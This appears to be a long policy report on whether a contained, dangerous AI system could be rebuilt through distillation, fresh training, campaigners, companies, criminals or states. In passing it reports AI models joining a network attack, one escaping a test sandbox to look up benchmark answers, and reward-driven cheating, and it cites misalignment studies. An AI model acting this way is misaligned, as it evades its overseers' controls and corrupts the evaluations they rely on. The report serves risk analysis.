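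Models distilled from the system before the shutdown would also survive it. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights are now public. If Anthropic had found a catastrophic flaw in Fable 5 and deleted the model, K3 would have kept whatever it had learned from Fable 5, and other developers could have distilled K3.

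Saved outputs alone are therefore unlikely to restore everything a frontier system could do. They could still give a rebuilder a good start. The new model could then improve without a teacher, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Training again from scratch

Training a new model from scratch has no such ceiling, because it does not depend on the old model's outputs. But it requires far more of the rebuilder, as the replication of GPT-3 shows. OpenAI described this language model in a May 2020 paper that explained the design in some detail, but the company released neither the weights nor the full training data. Ben Cottier of the research group Rethink Priorities studied the replication efforts that followed in a series of case studies, *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022).

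Meta made the closest copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, which has the same number of parameters (175 billion) and performed about as well overall, though worse on some tests. It came out in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it two months after OPT-175B. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, set out in 2020 to replicate GPT-3. In February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with donated computing power.

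These dates make replication look slower than it was. DeepMind had finished training Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, by the end of 2020 but did not announce it for another year. Cottier found that most comparable models came from developers pursuing their own research, and few were deliberate copies. An authority that watches for public announcements of a rebuild could learn of one a year late, and a developer could build a system with the same abilities without meaning to copy the original.

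Cottier identified the main obstacles as access to compute and a shortage of people who knew how to train models at that scale. Published research, open-source software and sponsors who lent their computers all helped. Meta's public logbook shows why experience mattered, since the GPT-3 paper had not prepared Meta's engineers for most of the problems they met. During about two months of training on 992 chips, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and training sometimes became unstable for reasons they had to work out as they went.

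Much of that know-how is now widespread, and reaching a given level of ability costs far less than it used to. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that training the company's GPT-2 model cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 he reported that his open-source program nanochat could match GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, in three hours on eight rented chips. The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of repeating a frontier model may not fall as quickly, because GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards and researchers have had years to practise on it. A frontier training run today costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI projects more than $1 billion by 2027, according to CNAS. For now, only large companies and governments could afford to repeat one.

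### How far behind the open models are

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how soon an ability spreads beyond anyone's control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting back to the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier leading open models were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out.

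Other general measures give similar results. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. They used Epoch's index of overall ability, which combines results from many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete.

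These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, probably because developers of open models train on the public questions or very similar ones. It also found that the gap had grown since January 2025, and its authors suspect the gap is even wider on real work. They acknowledge that other biases exaggerate the gap, such as outside hosting companies running open models badly.

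Hacking skills matter most when rebuilding a system that was shut down for breaking into networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3. But in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

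If developers contained a system today that was about as capable as the best public models, and current trends continued, an open-weight equivalent would appear between March and October 2027, assuming a lag of 3 to 10 months. A system dangerous enough to need containing might well be an unreleased one ahead of the public models, as OpenAI's research model was, and an equivalent would then take longer to appear. Raschka notes that the companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything.

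The wait for another closed model could be much shorter. Within two weeks in February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. A government that shut down only one company's system might find that two competitors already had an equivalent.

### If the leaders stopped

All these estimates come from a period when the leading companies served their best models to the public and published at least some of their research. If the companies stopped doing both after a catastrophe, followers could no longer use those models to generate training examples and grade their own models' work, and they would lose new publications showing which methods succeed. They could then take longer to reach the same level.

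How much longer the followers would take depends on how much they rely on copying. If distillation is the core of their strategy, as the NSA, CISA and FBI believe, a shutdown could slow them considerably. Meta needed 23 months to match GPT-3 without its outputs, but developers now have far more money and experience, and their existing models can help with the research. The companies behind the best open models also have capable researchers, and people who worked on the contained system might join them. A lag of a year or two seems plausible, but no past case is similar enough to support a firm estimate.

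The lag could grow even without a shutdown. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training continuously on user feedback, which developers of downloadable models have less of. A longer lag would give defenders more time after a containment, but the contained system would also have been further ahead of any AI they could use against it.

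### Whether the danger would return

A rebuilt system could have the old abilities without the disposition that made it dangerous, such as a willingness to break into computers to get a better score. The evidence on this is limited and comes from much smaller cases.

What a model picks up through distillation depends partly on which model is being trained. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed through number sequences in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting models, so an outsider who trained a different model on saved outputs would probably not transfer hidden tendencies like these. The new model would still learn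 behaviour that is visible in the outputs, such as cheating if it were trained on transcripts of successful cheating.

Fresh training can produce the same ability with different behaviour. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same task, changing only the random values. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on unusual sentences where the subject and object had swapped places. The study used a small model and a language exercise, but it shows that models with similar test scores can behave differently in new situations.

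Some dispositions follow more predictably from training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and other models showed a weaker effect. The Hugging Face incident is similar in some ways, since GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack alongside the research model. Both had been trained with reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue a high score by whatever means work. A rebuilder who used similar tasks and rewards, with no more care than the first developer, should expect similar problems.

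A rebuilt system would probably not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic considers models from unauthorised distillation unlikely to keep them, and the Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI told a US House committee they are often lost. When AISI tested open models on hacking tasks, safeguards were barely an obstacle. A rebuilder could add new safeguards and might even produce a system that reliably does what its owner wants. Whether that system was safer than the original would depend on what the owner wanted it for.

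## People who would rebuild out of outrage or conviction

Some people who might rebuild a contained AI system would believe they were doing the right thing. They might miss the system, think that shutting it down was a killing, or believe that the world needs what it offered. The term "moral actor" covers all of them without implying that they are right. Their reasons matter for prevention because some would accept a good substitute, or a promise to keep the weights, instead of a rebuild. Punishment may only make someone who thinks the shutdown was a crime more determined.

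No group has yet campaigned for the return of a catastrophically dangerous system, so the best evidence comes from people who lost access to an ordinary one, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warmth, though in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made it too flattering. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Old conversations were automatically moved to the closest GPT-5 equivalent, according to release notes quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

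When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5, some users complained about disrupted work, and others grieved. Three days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he called the sudden withdrawal a mistake and said that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

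The reprieve covered only paying users and lasted six months. In late September users noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional conversations to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was a safety measure. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put that at about 100,000 people. Campaigners objected that free users could not select the model at all. That is a fair criticism of the percentage, but it is unclear how many more people would have chosen GPT-4o if they could.

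The campaigners revived a petition from April 2025 to keep the model available, and it had over 13,000 signatures on 2 February (PiunikaWeb, 2026). OpenAI retired the model anyway. On 28 February more than 30 people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters and brought several hundred paper cranes. By 11 October the petition had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

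In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement demanded access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, an apology and the release of the model's text-only weights. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. QbitAI reported in October that OpenAI had not responded.

These requests attracted far fewer people than the original petition. QbitAI counted 472 signatures on a February petition for the weights under a non-commercial research licence. Another petition had 1,234 the day after the retirement, according to its organiser, Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*.

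### What the campaigners wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first wave of protest through 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and developed ten labels for what people said. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend, and about 13% described relying on it as a tool. These figures include the 6% that did both. More than half the posts fitted none of the labels.

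Lai then used lists of words to test whether people who felt deprived of a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights. Of the posts with coercive words such as "forced", 51.6% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of posts that described little or no loss of choice. But only 31 posts used coercive words, so the higher figure represents 16 posts. People who complain of being forced are likely to bring up their rights anyway. Lai calls coercion a catalyst for the protest but acknowledges that the data show only an association. The #keep4o movement cited the same figures as proof that the revolt was "mathematically predictable".

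People who complained of losing a choice used the language of grief about as often as people who didn't. Missing the system and resenting how the company removed it therefore seem to be partly separate grievances, so a remedy for one may do little to resolve the other.

Wu covered a longer period, using GPT-4o mini to sort 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to the end of March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship and 28% the lack of an equivalent substitute. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility and 42% wanted access. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation, open weights or some other way to use the model independently. Wu has not yet tested how reliably GPT-4o mini sorted the demands, so these percentages are provisional, but they are consistent with the petitions. Most campaigners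 wanted OpenAI to keep running the service, and few asked for what they would need to run it themselves.

### Imitations of GPT-4o

A few users tried to rebuild GPT-4o without OpenAI's help. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some were training versions on their own computers with outputs from the original, which was still available through OpenAI's paid service for developers. In *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch*, a user describes trying to bring back a companion called Luca by training Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 16,050 conversations. The user wrote, "He came back 100%," but published no comparison with the original.

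This is distillation from an archive, done at home. Early copies of ChatGPT picked up its style much better than its abilities, and many of these users missed the style. One of them wrote in *Reconstructing GPT-4o-like Assistant*, a forum discussion, that the goal was to recover the assistant's personality and continuity rather than the full model. The same method would be much less useful to someone who wanted a dangerous system for its hacking skills.

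Other campaigners planned copycat services for fellow users. In the petition *Open Source GPT-4o*, Damore promised guides to two versions that people could run themselves, a small one for beginners and a larger one based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Damore described the larger one as having 67 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-V3 has. The guides were still unfinished as of *999*, an update to the petition.

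GPT-4o is a weak comparison for a catastrophic system in several ways. OpenAI retired it as an outdated product, and outsiders have not shown that any imitation equals it. OpenAI also did not cut off all access. It plans to keep two dated versions available to developers until 14 January 2027, though Wu notes that the later version people knew from ChatGPT left the developer service in February 2026. If GPT-4o had just killed thousands of people, many of its supporters would probably have abandoned it. But far more people could depend on a more capable system, and it might be better at persuading them to help it.

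### Other reasons to bring a system back

Most people would not rebuild an AI system out of attachment alone. Jaime Banks studied users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, and found that some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service while others mourned it as dead. As Lai explains, their response depended on whether they thought the companion could exist outside the app. People who think it can may be content with an imitation. Time might also help. Within days, one #keep4o user wondered whether to get used to Google's Gemini.

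Somebody who believes the system was a person has a stronger reason to act. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He invited a lawyer to represent it and published conversations with it, and Google fired him. Lemoine did not take the weights, but his case shows that this belief can lead an insider to break a company's rules. He also wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, a demand a company could meet without releasing anything. Evidence that a model only imitates talk about feelings might persuade some believers, but others will hold out because scientists have no agreed test for sentience.

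The #keep4o movement argues that a system's benefits outweigh its dangers. Its press release describes GPT-4o as an aid that neurodivergent people rely on, and rejects the claim that it is emotionally dangerous. It cites a survey of 604 people in which 47% of those who used the model for accessibility said their therapist viewed this positively. Campaigners ran the survey among users, so it probably missed people who had stopped using GPT-4o because it harmed them. The argument is still reasonable, since a shutdown can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Anyone who reasons this way should in principle change their mind if the danger turns out to be large enough, or if something safer offers the same help.

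A few people think that AI should eventually take over from humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for this succession and not resist it. He did not urge anyone to defy a shutdown, but a person with similar views could see containment as humans clinging to power, and might not consider human losses a decisive objection to rebuilding the system. It may be more persuasive to question whether this particular system deserves to succeed humanity, for instance if it caused a disaster while trying to cheat on a test. Daniel Faggella, who organises events about a "worthy successor" to humanity, thinks a successor should meet certain standards, such as being conscious.

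Some scientists would see the danger itself as a reason to rebuild. In 2005 US government researchers and their colleagues announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed an estimated 50 million people. They wanted to learn why the virus was so deadly. They worked from genetic sequences that other scientists had recovered from preserved tissue, including tissue from a body buried in Alaskan permafrost. The team had official approval and a high-security laboratory. A researcher who wanted to study a contained AI system might be less careful, particularly if the developer refused all access to the original. Supervised access could remove the need for a private copy, although some researchers would still object to the terms.

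Other people may object mainly to who gave the order. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, then lifted the controls within weeks. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) cites this as a reason for Europe to treat open-source AI as a strategic priority, because outsiders can otherwise withdraw Europe's access to AI. This is an argument for independence, not for rebuilding a dangerous system. However, a government that already distrusts American control could see the next shutdown as an attempt to keep the technology from America's rivals. That government would want to examine the evidence itself and have a say in the decision.

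### How common these beliefs are

A substantial minority of Americans think that sentient AI already exists. In a 2023 survey, one in five adults thought that some AI was sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). In a later wave, in November and December 2024, 17% of 1,099 adults said that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% said they don't and 38% were unsure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

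Few of these people are potential rebuilders. In the later survey, 66% of respondents also wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, whether to protect people or the AI. The researchers put the same questions to a second sample, recruited through an online research platform, that had more experience of AI, and only 11% thought sentient AI existed. If experience makes people more sceptical, those with the skills to rebuild a system may be less likely than the general public to see it as a victim, though Lemoine was an exception. Both surveys predate the #keep4o campaign and the much more capable models of 2026.

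Support for AI succeeding humanity is harder to measure, because surveys have rarely asked about it directly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under one in ten Americans wanted expert-level AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Most of them probably want better products or economic growth, so this is a poor measure of how many would welcome humanity being replaced. Probably few would, but even a few can matter when one person can act against everyone else's judgement, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

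### The encryption key of 2007

Attempts to suppress something can also recruit people who had no interest in it before. In February 2007 an internet forum user published a key that helped unlock films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. In April the body that licensed the discs' copy-protection system, AACS, began demanding that websites remove the key. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg deleted posts containing it. Digg's users responded by reposting it until the site's founder, Kevin Rose, gave in that evening. A Google search for the key found about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning. People printed it on T-shirts and put it in a song.

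Most of the people who posted the key had no plans to copy a film. They were protesting against an attempt to ban a number, and the protest took almost no effort because the key was only 16 bytes long. A model file of 1 terabyte is about 60 billion times larger, and someone without the file would have to pay for a new training run. Outrage can lead many people to share something that is easy to copy, but it does not give them the chips or skilled staff needed to train a model.

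The comparison is closer when copies of the weights have already escaped. Thousands of angry people could then help keep a download available, even if few of them could run the model. If a thief has published an encrypted copy, the key needed to use it would be another short number. The film industry could at least change the key for new discs, although hackers found the replacement before those discs went on sale. A developer cannot change the key to a copy that other people already have. It would be wise to keep such keys secret from the start, because a public campaign to remove a leaked one would probably spread it further.

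### Reducing the wish to rebuild

Developers and governments could respond to people with moral reasons for rebuilding a dangerous system by publishing the evidence of danger, holding an independent hearing before deleting the system, preserving it under supervision or offering a safer substitute. None of these would satisfy everyone. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each could help.

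| Motive | Published evidence | Independent hearing | Supervised preservation | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the system | Little | Some | Some | Much, if it keeps the personality |
| Belief that it was a being wrongly killed | Little | Some | Some, though storage may look like prison | Little |
| Belief that its benefits outweighed its dangers | Much, from a trusted source | Some | Little | Much |
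| Belief that AI should succeed humanity | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Wish to study it | Little | Little | Much | Some |
| Rejection of the authority | Some, if others can check it | Much, if they accept the panel | Little | Little |

Published evidence works best when it comes from someone other than the developer. OpenAI had admitted that one version of GPT-4o was too flattering, and seven lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that the model emotionally manipulated users. The movement dismissed such concerns as stigma. Yet the coalition that asked for the weights in July relied on OpenAI's own 2024 safety assessment, which had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. Campaigners who cite a low rating to argue for release would at least find it awkward to ignore a high one, especially from independent evaluators. The evaluators would have to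 leave out details that could help someone rebuild the system.

A hearing would address complaints about how the decision was made, which Wu's figures suggest were common. It should come after containment, because an emergency leaves no time for one beforehand. Platformer recommended giving users several months' notice before a model is withdrawn, but made an exception for catastrophic risk. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Once the system is contained, a panel could hear from users who depended on it and from someone appointed to argue for the system's own interests. The panel would need a deadline, because the system could be stolen while it deliberates. Objectors who lose may end up angrier than before if they believe the panel was rigged, so it should include people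 they trust. Foreign governments are unlikely to accept a panel chosen by the country that ordered the shutdown.

The July coalition's fallback request suggests that supervised preservation could satisfy some campaigners who want much more. *Save GPT-4o* (2026) likewise cited Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its retired models. But a catastrophic system's guards might include a sympathiser willing to steal it. One of Haggstrom's readers suggested a compromise, a secure archive with a deletion date. This would help scientists most, but it would disappoint people who want to talk to the system again, and the deletion date could prompt a new campaign.

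OpenAI offered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as substitutes for GPT-4o, with improvements to their personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, but many campaigners did not accept them as equivalent. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o. Users petitioned OpenAI to publish the weights of both models. A substitute would do more good if people could try it before the original was removed and could rely on it to remain available. A safe substitute is feasible for companionship or help with writing, where the useful behaviour can be separated from the danger. If a system was shut down because of its skill at breaking into networks, a safe substitute would have to lack that skill, and security researchers who had used it to find flaws would still have a reason to want the original.

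## People who would rebuild for profit or power

An amoral actor would rebuild a contained AI system for money or power, without regard to whether that is right. A hearing or a promise to preserve the weights would mean little to such an actor. Amoral actors should be easier to discourage than believers in one respect, since they have no reason to continue once the project no longer brings them money or power. But companies and states can afford a new training run, which no group of campaigners could.

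### How an incident can advertise a system

A catastrophe would show competitors that the system was both dangerous and effective. Barnett points out that a catastrophically dangerous model would be highly capable, so people would have strong incentives to build one despite the risks, and they would probably disagree about how large the risks were. If an AI system broke into several governments' networks, it would alarm the public, but it would also show an intelligence agency that such break-ins were possible. The Soviet Union had a small atomic bomb project and good spies before August 1945. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put the project under a special committee with sweeping powers, and the first Soviet test followed in 1949.

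Rivals can also blame the developer's carelessness rather than the design. Four months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the main cause was the operators' violations of procedure. The agency's safety advisers did not put much more weight on the reactor's design until 1992. The plant's last reactor, of the same type, ran with modifications until December 2000.

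A competitor could also blame the Hugging Face incident on carelessness, since OpenAI had let the test continue after an early alert, and conclude that it only needed better procedures. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, a month after that incident, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. Similar behaviour at two companies suggests that the way developers train these models is at least partly to blame. After a worse incident, investigators could test comparable systems elsewhere, which would make it harder for competitors to dismiss the incident as carelessness.

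### Companies

A company might rebuild the system for revenue, and perhaps for control of a market. The largest companies already have the chips, data and staff, and need something profitable to run in the data centres they have paid for. Barnett writes that AI companies tend to select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and see enormous personal rewards in continuing to develop it. He expects companies to lobby against restraint, and cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

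Companies also have a lot to lose. They have bank accounts, customers and executives whom a court can reach, and any employee could report a secret training run. But liability for damage is a limited deterrent, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion believes that a rebuild has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $5 billion. If the system would earn $20 billion, rebuilding it looks profitable to shareholders even though the expected damage is five times that. Penalties for starting the training run, such as revoking a licence or imprisoning executives, don't depend on whether the company could pay for the damage.

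Some companies give up dangerous abilities without a court order. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. The company had found that hacking skill rose steadily with further training, partly because general coding data contained security material. It removed such material from the data and from the reinforcement-learning tasks. To measure the effect, Moonshot had models write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%, so the released model failed twice as often. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored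 85.7%, so Moonshot accepted falling behind a direct competitor.

Moonshot's sacrifice was real but small. K3.1 Pro scored far above K3's 33.3% on the same test and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three simulated networks. Moonshot's rule also delays the spread of hacking skill without ruling it out, because it compares Moonshot's models with closed ones already on the market and so will allow the release of more skilled models as the closed ones improve.

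Moonshot may also have had political reasons. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Constantin notes that in July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, on top of the accusations that it had distilled Anthropic's models. Whatever its motives, Moonshot was under pressure from two governments and found it worthwhile to remove some dangerous ability while it could still sell the rest.

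After a company abandons a technology, it may return to it, or others may take it up. In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down Facebook's facial recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It kept the underlying software, and in October 2024 it announced new uses of facial recognition to catch fraudulent advertisements and help people recover accounts. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them. It did not go back, because it had substitutes to sell. But scientists later traced new emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, from 2013 onwards to eastern China, where small makers of insulating foam were using it because it was cheap and they saw little chance of getting caught. Emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down.

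### Criminals

Criminals would want a system for fraud, extortion or hacking that they could sell. They could not afford a frontier training run, but they might run stolen or open weights on a few rented chips. Fines and liability hardly affect people who are hiding from the police. The best evidence of what does affect them comes from two criminal networks that police shut down while the leaders remained free.

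Emotet was a large set of infected computers, or botnet, whose operators sold access to other criminals. It infected more than 1.6 million computers and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In January 2021, Eurojust announced in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* that authorities from eight countries had taken control of its infrastructure.

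Emotet returned on 14 November, less than ten months later, with help from other criminals. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported that Emotet relied on the gang behind TrickBot, another malicious program, to infect its first new computers. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who believed that the operators of the Conti ransomware, which had used Emotet, greatly influenced its return. But recovery was slow. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* found that the control servers returned in November but that infected computers began to accumulate only in mid-January. By March 2022, about 130,000 computers had been infected, 8% of the earlier total, though that total had built up over a longer period.

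In July 2022 Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet. Emotet had spread mainly through these small programs embedded in documents. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* reported that Emotet had returned after its break, but the security company ESET (2023) found that its operators struggled to replace macros with anything as effective. Their campaigns shrank and then stopped in April 2023. ESET thought the operators had probably found a new method, so Microsoft's change may not have defeated them. Still, the change may have done more lasting harm than the police operation, because it made the business harder for anyone who tried it.

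LockBit returned much faster. The gang's ransomware encrypted a victim's files until the victim paid. According to Trend Micro, LockBit rented it out to criminals known as affiliates and took 20% of each ransom. Police seized the gang's websites on 19 February 2024. Ten days later, *Is the LockBit gang resuming its operation?* (Paganini, 2024) reported that the gang had launched new attacks with updated software and appeared to have fully recovered.

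That judgement was premature. *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, from Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, reported in May that monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and active affiliates from 194 to 69. LockBit had padded its new website with old victims and other gangs' attacks. The agency also named the leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him, and three governments sanctioned him. The security company Arete expects the sanctions to discourage victims from paying, which would hurt LockBit more than embarrassment. According to Bitdefender (2026), the gang dropped out of the top ten in October 2024 and claimed no victims from June to November 2025.

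LockBit then recovered some of its strength. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 163 LockBit victims in the first quarter of 2026, about 8% of all those that ransomware gangs listed on their websites. That put LockBit in fourth place, assuming that its listed victims were genuine this time. Its share before the takedown had been 20% to 30%, so after two years it had regained roughly a third of its former share. It had also shifted away from the United States, which had the most aggressive police. Americans fell from more than half of its victims to about a fifth.

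Across all ransomware gangs, the number of listed victims more than doubled, from 977 in the first quarter of 2024 to 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026, partly because affiliates of broken gangs joined others. One criminal who had worked with LockBit and several other gangs left the largest, Qilin, after a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission and founded The Gentlemen. The new gang claimed 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than LockBit. Taking down a named group is a poor measure of success if its members can use their skills elsewhere.

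A criminal rebuild of an AI system could be faster than Emotet's, since running stolen weights does not require infecting thousands of computers first. Paying the thieves to delete their copy would be pointless, because investigators found that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid. Extortionists need working banks and victims who can pay, which gives them a reason not to rebuild a system that might destroy either, but it would be unwise to count on their restraint beyond that. In December 2022 LockBit apologised for an attack on a children's hospital and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed and built 127 more attacks.

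### States

A state might want a rebuilt system for military advantage, espionage or economic growth. It could steal the weights or pay for a training run, and make the project legal at home. Barnett adds that a state could stockpile chips before a ban, or keep them in military data centres closed to inspectors. Fines would do little to deter a state. If the project is exposed, the state can lose trade and allies, and rivals might threaten force, but a government that thinks its survival is at stake may accept both risks.

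The A. Q. Khan network shows how a state can shelter people who spread a dangerous technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a supplier of the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. In 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and used them to build the country's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons. From about 1987 he and his suppliers provided centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

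Khan's trade lasted about 16 years. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme. Exposure ended Khan's business, but his own government largely spared him punishment. He confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. He spent five years under house arrest.

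Breaking up A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network did not recover what it had already sold. Iran and North Korea went on to enrich uranium. Libya had paid for centrifuges and a bomb design but never got a working enrichment plant, so buying the parts was no substitute for people who knew how to use them. Investigators also found digital weapon designs on computers belonging to a Swiss family of suppliers. The Swiss government had the files destroyed in 2007, but prosecutors later found copies in their own archives. Stolen model weights would be easier to smuggle than centrifuges, which have to be shipped, although the chips needed for training are bulky enough for customs officers to find.

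States sometimes give up a dangerous technology for good. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and announced this in 1993. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that the bombs were gone. The military threat South Africa feared had receded, and its white minority government expected to lose power. The country has not rebuilt the bombs, although it kept the enriched uranium. Libya also gave up its nuclear weapons program, but in 2011 rebels overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, with help from NATO air strikes. North Korea cited this as proof that disarming had been a mistake.

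One state's decision to abandon a weapon does not bind another. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964 after testing its engine on the ground, partly because ordinary ballistic missiles worked better. Russia announced a missile of the same kind in 2018 and said in October 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres. The cases in which restraint has lasted suggest that states forgo a technology while they have little use for it, but a powerful AI system would have many uses.

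### When self-interest and conviction mix

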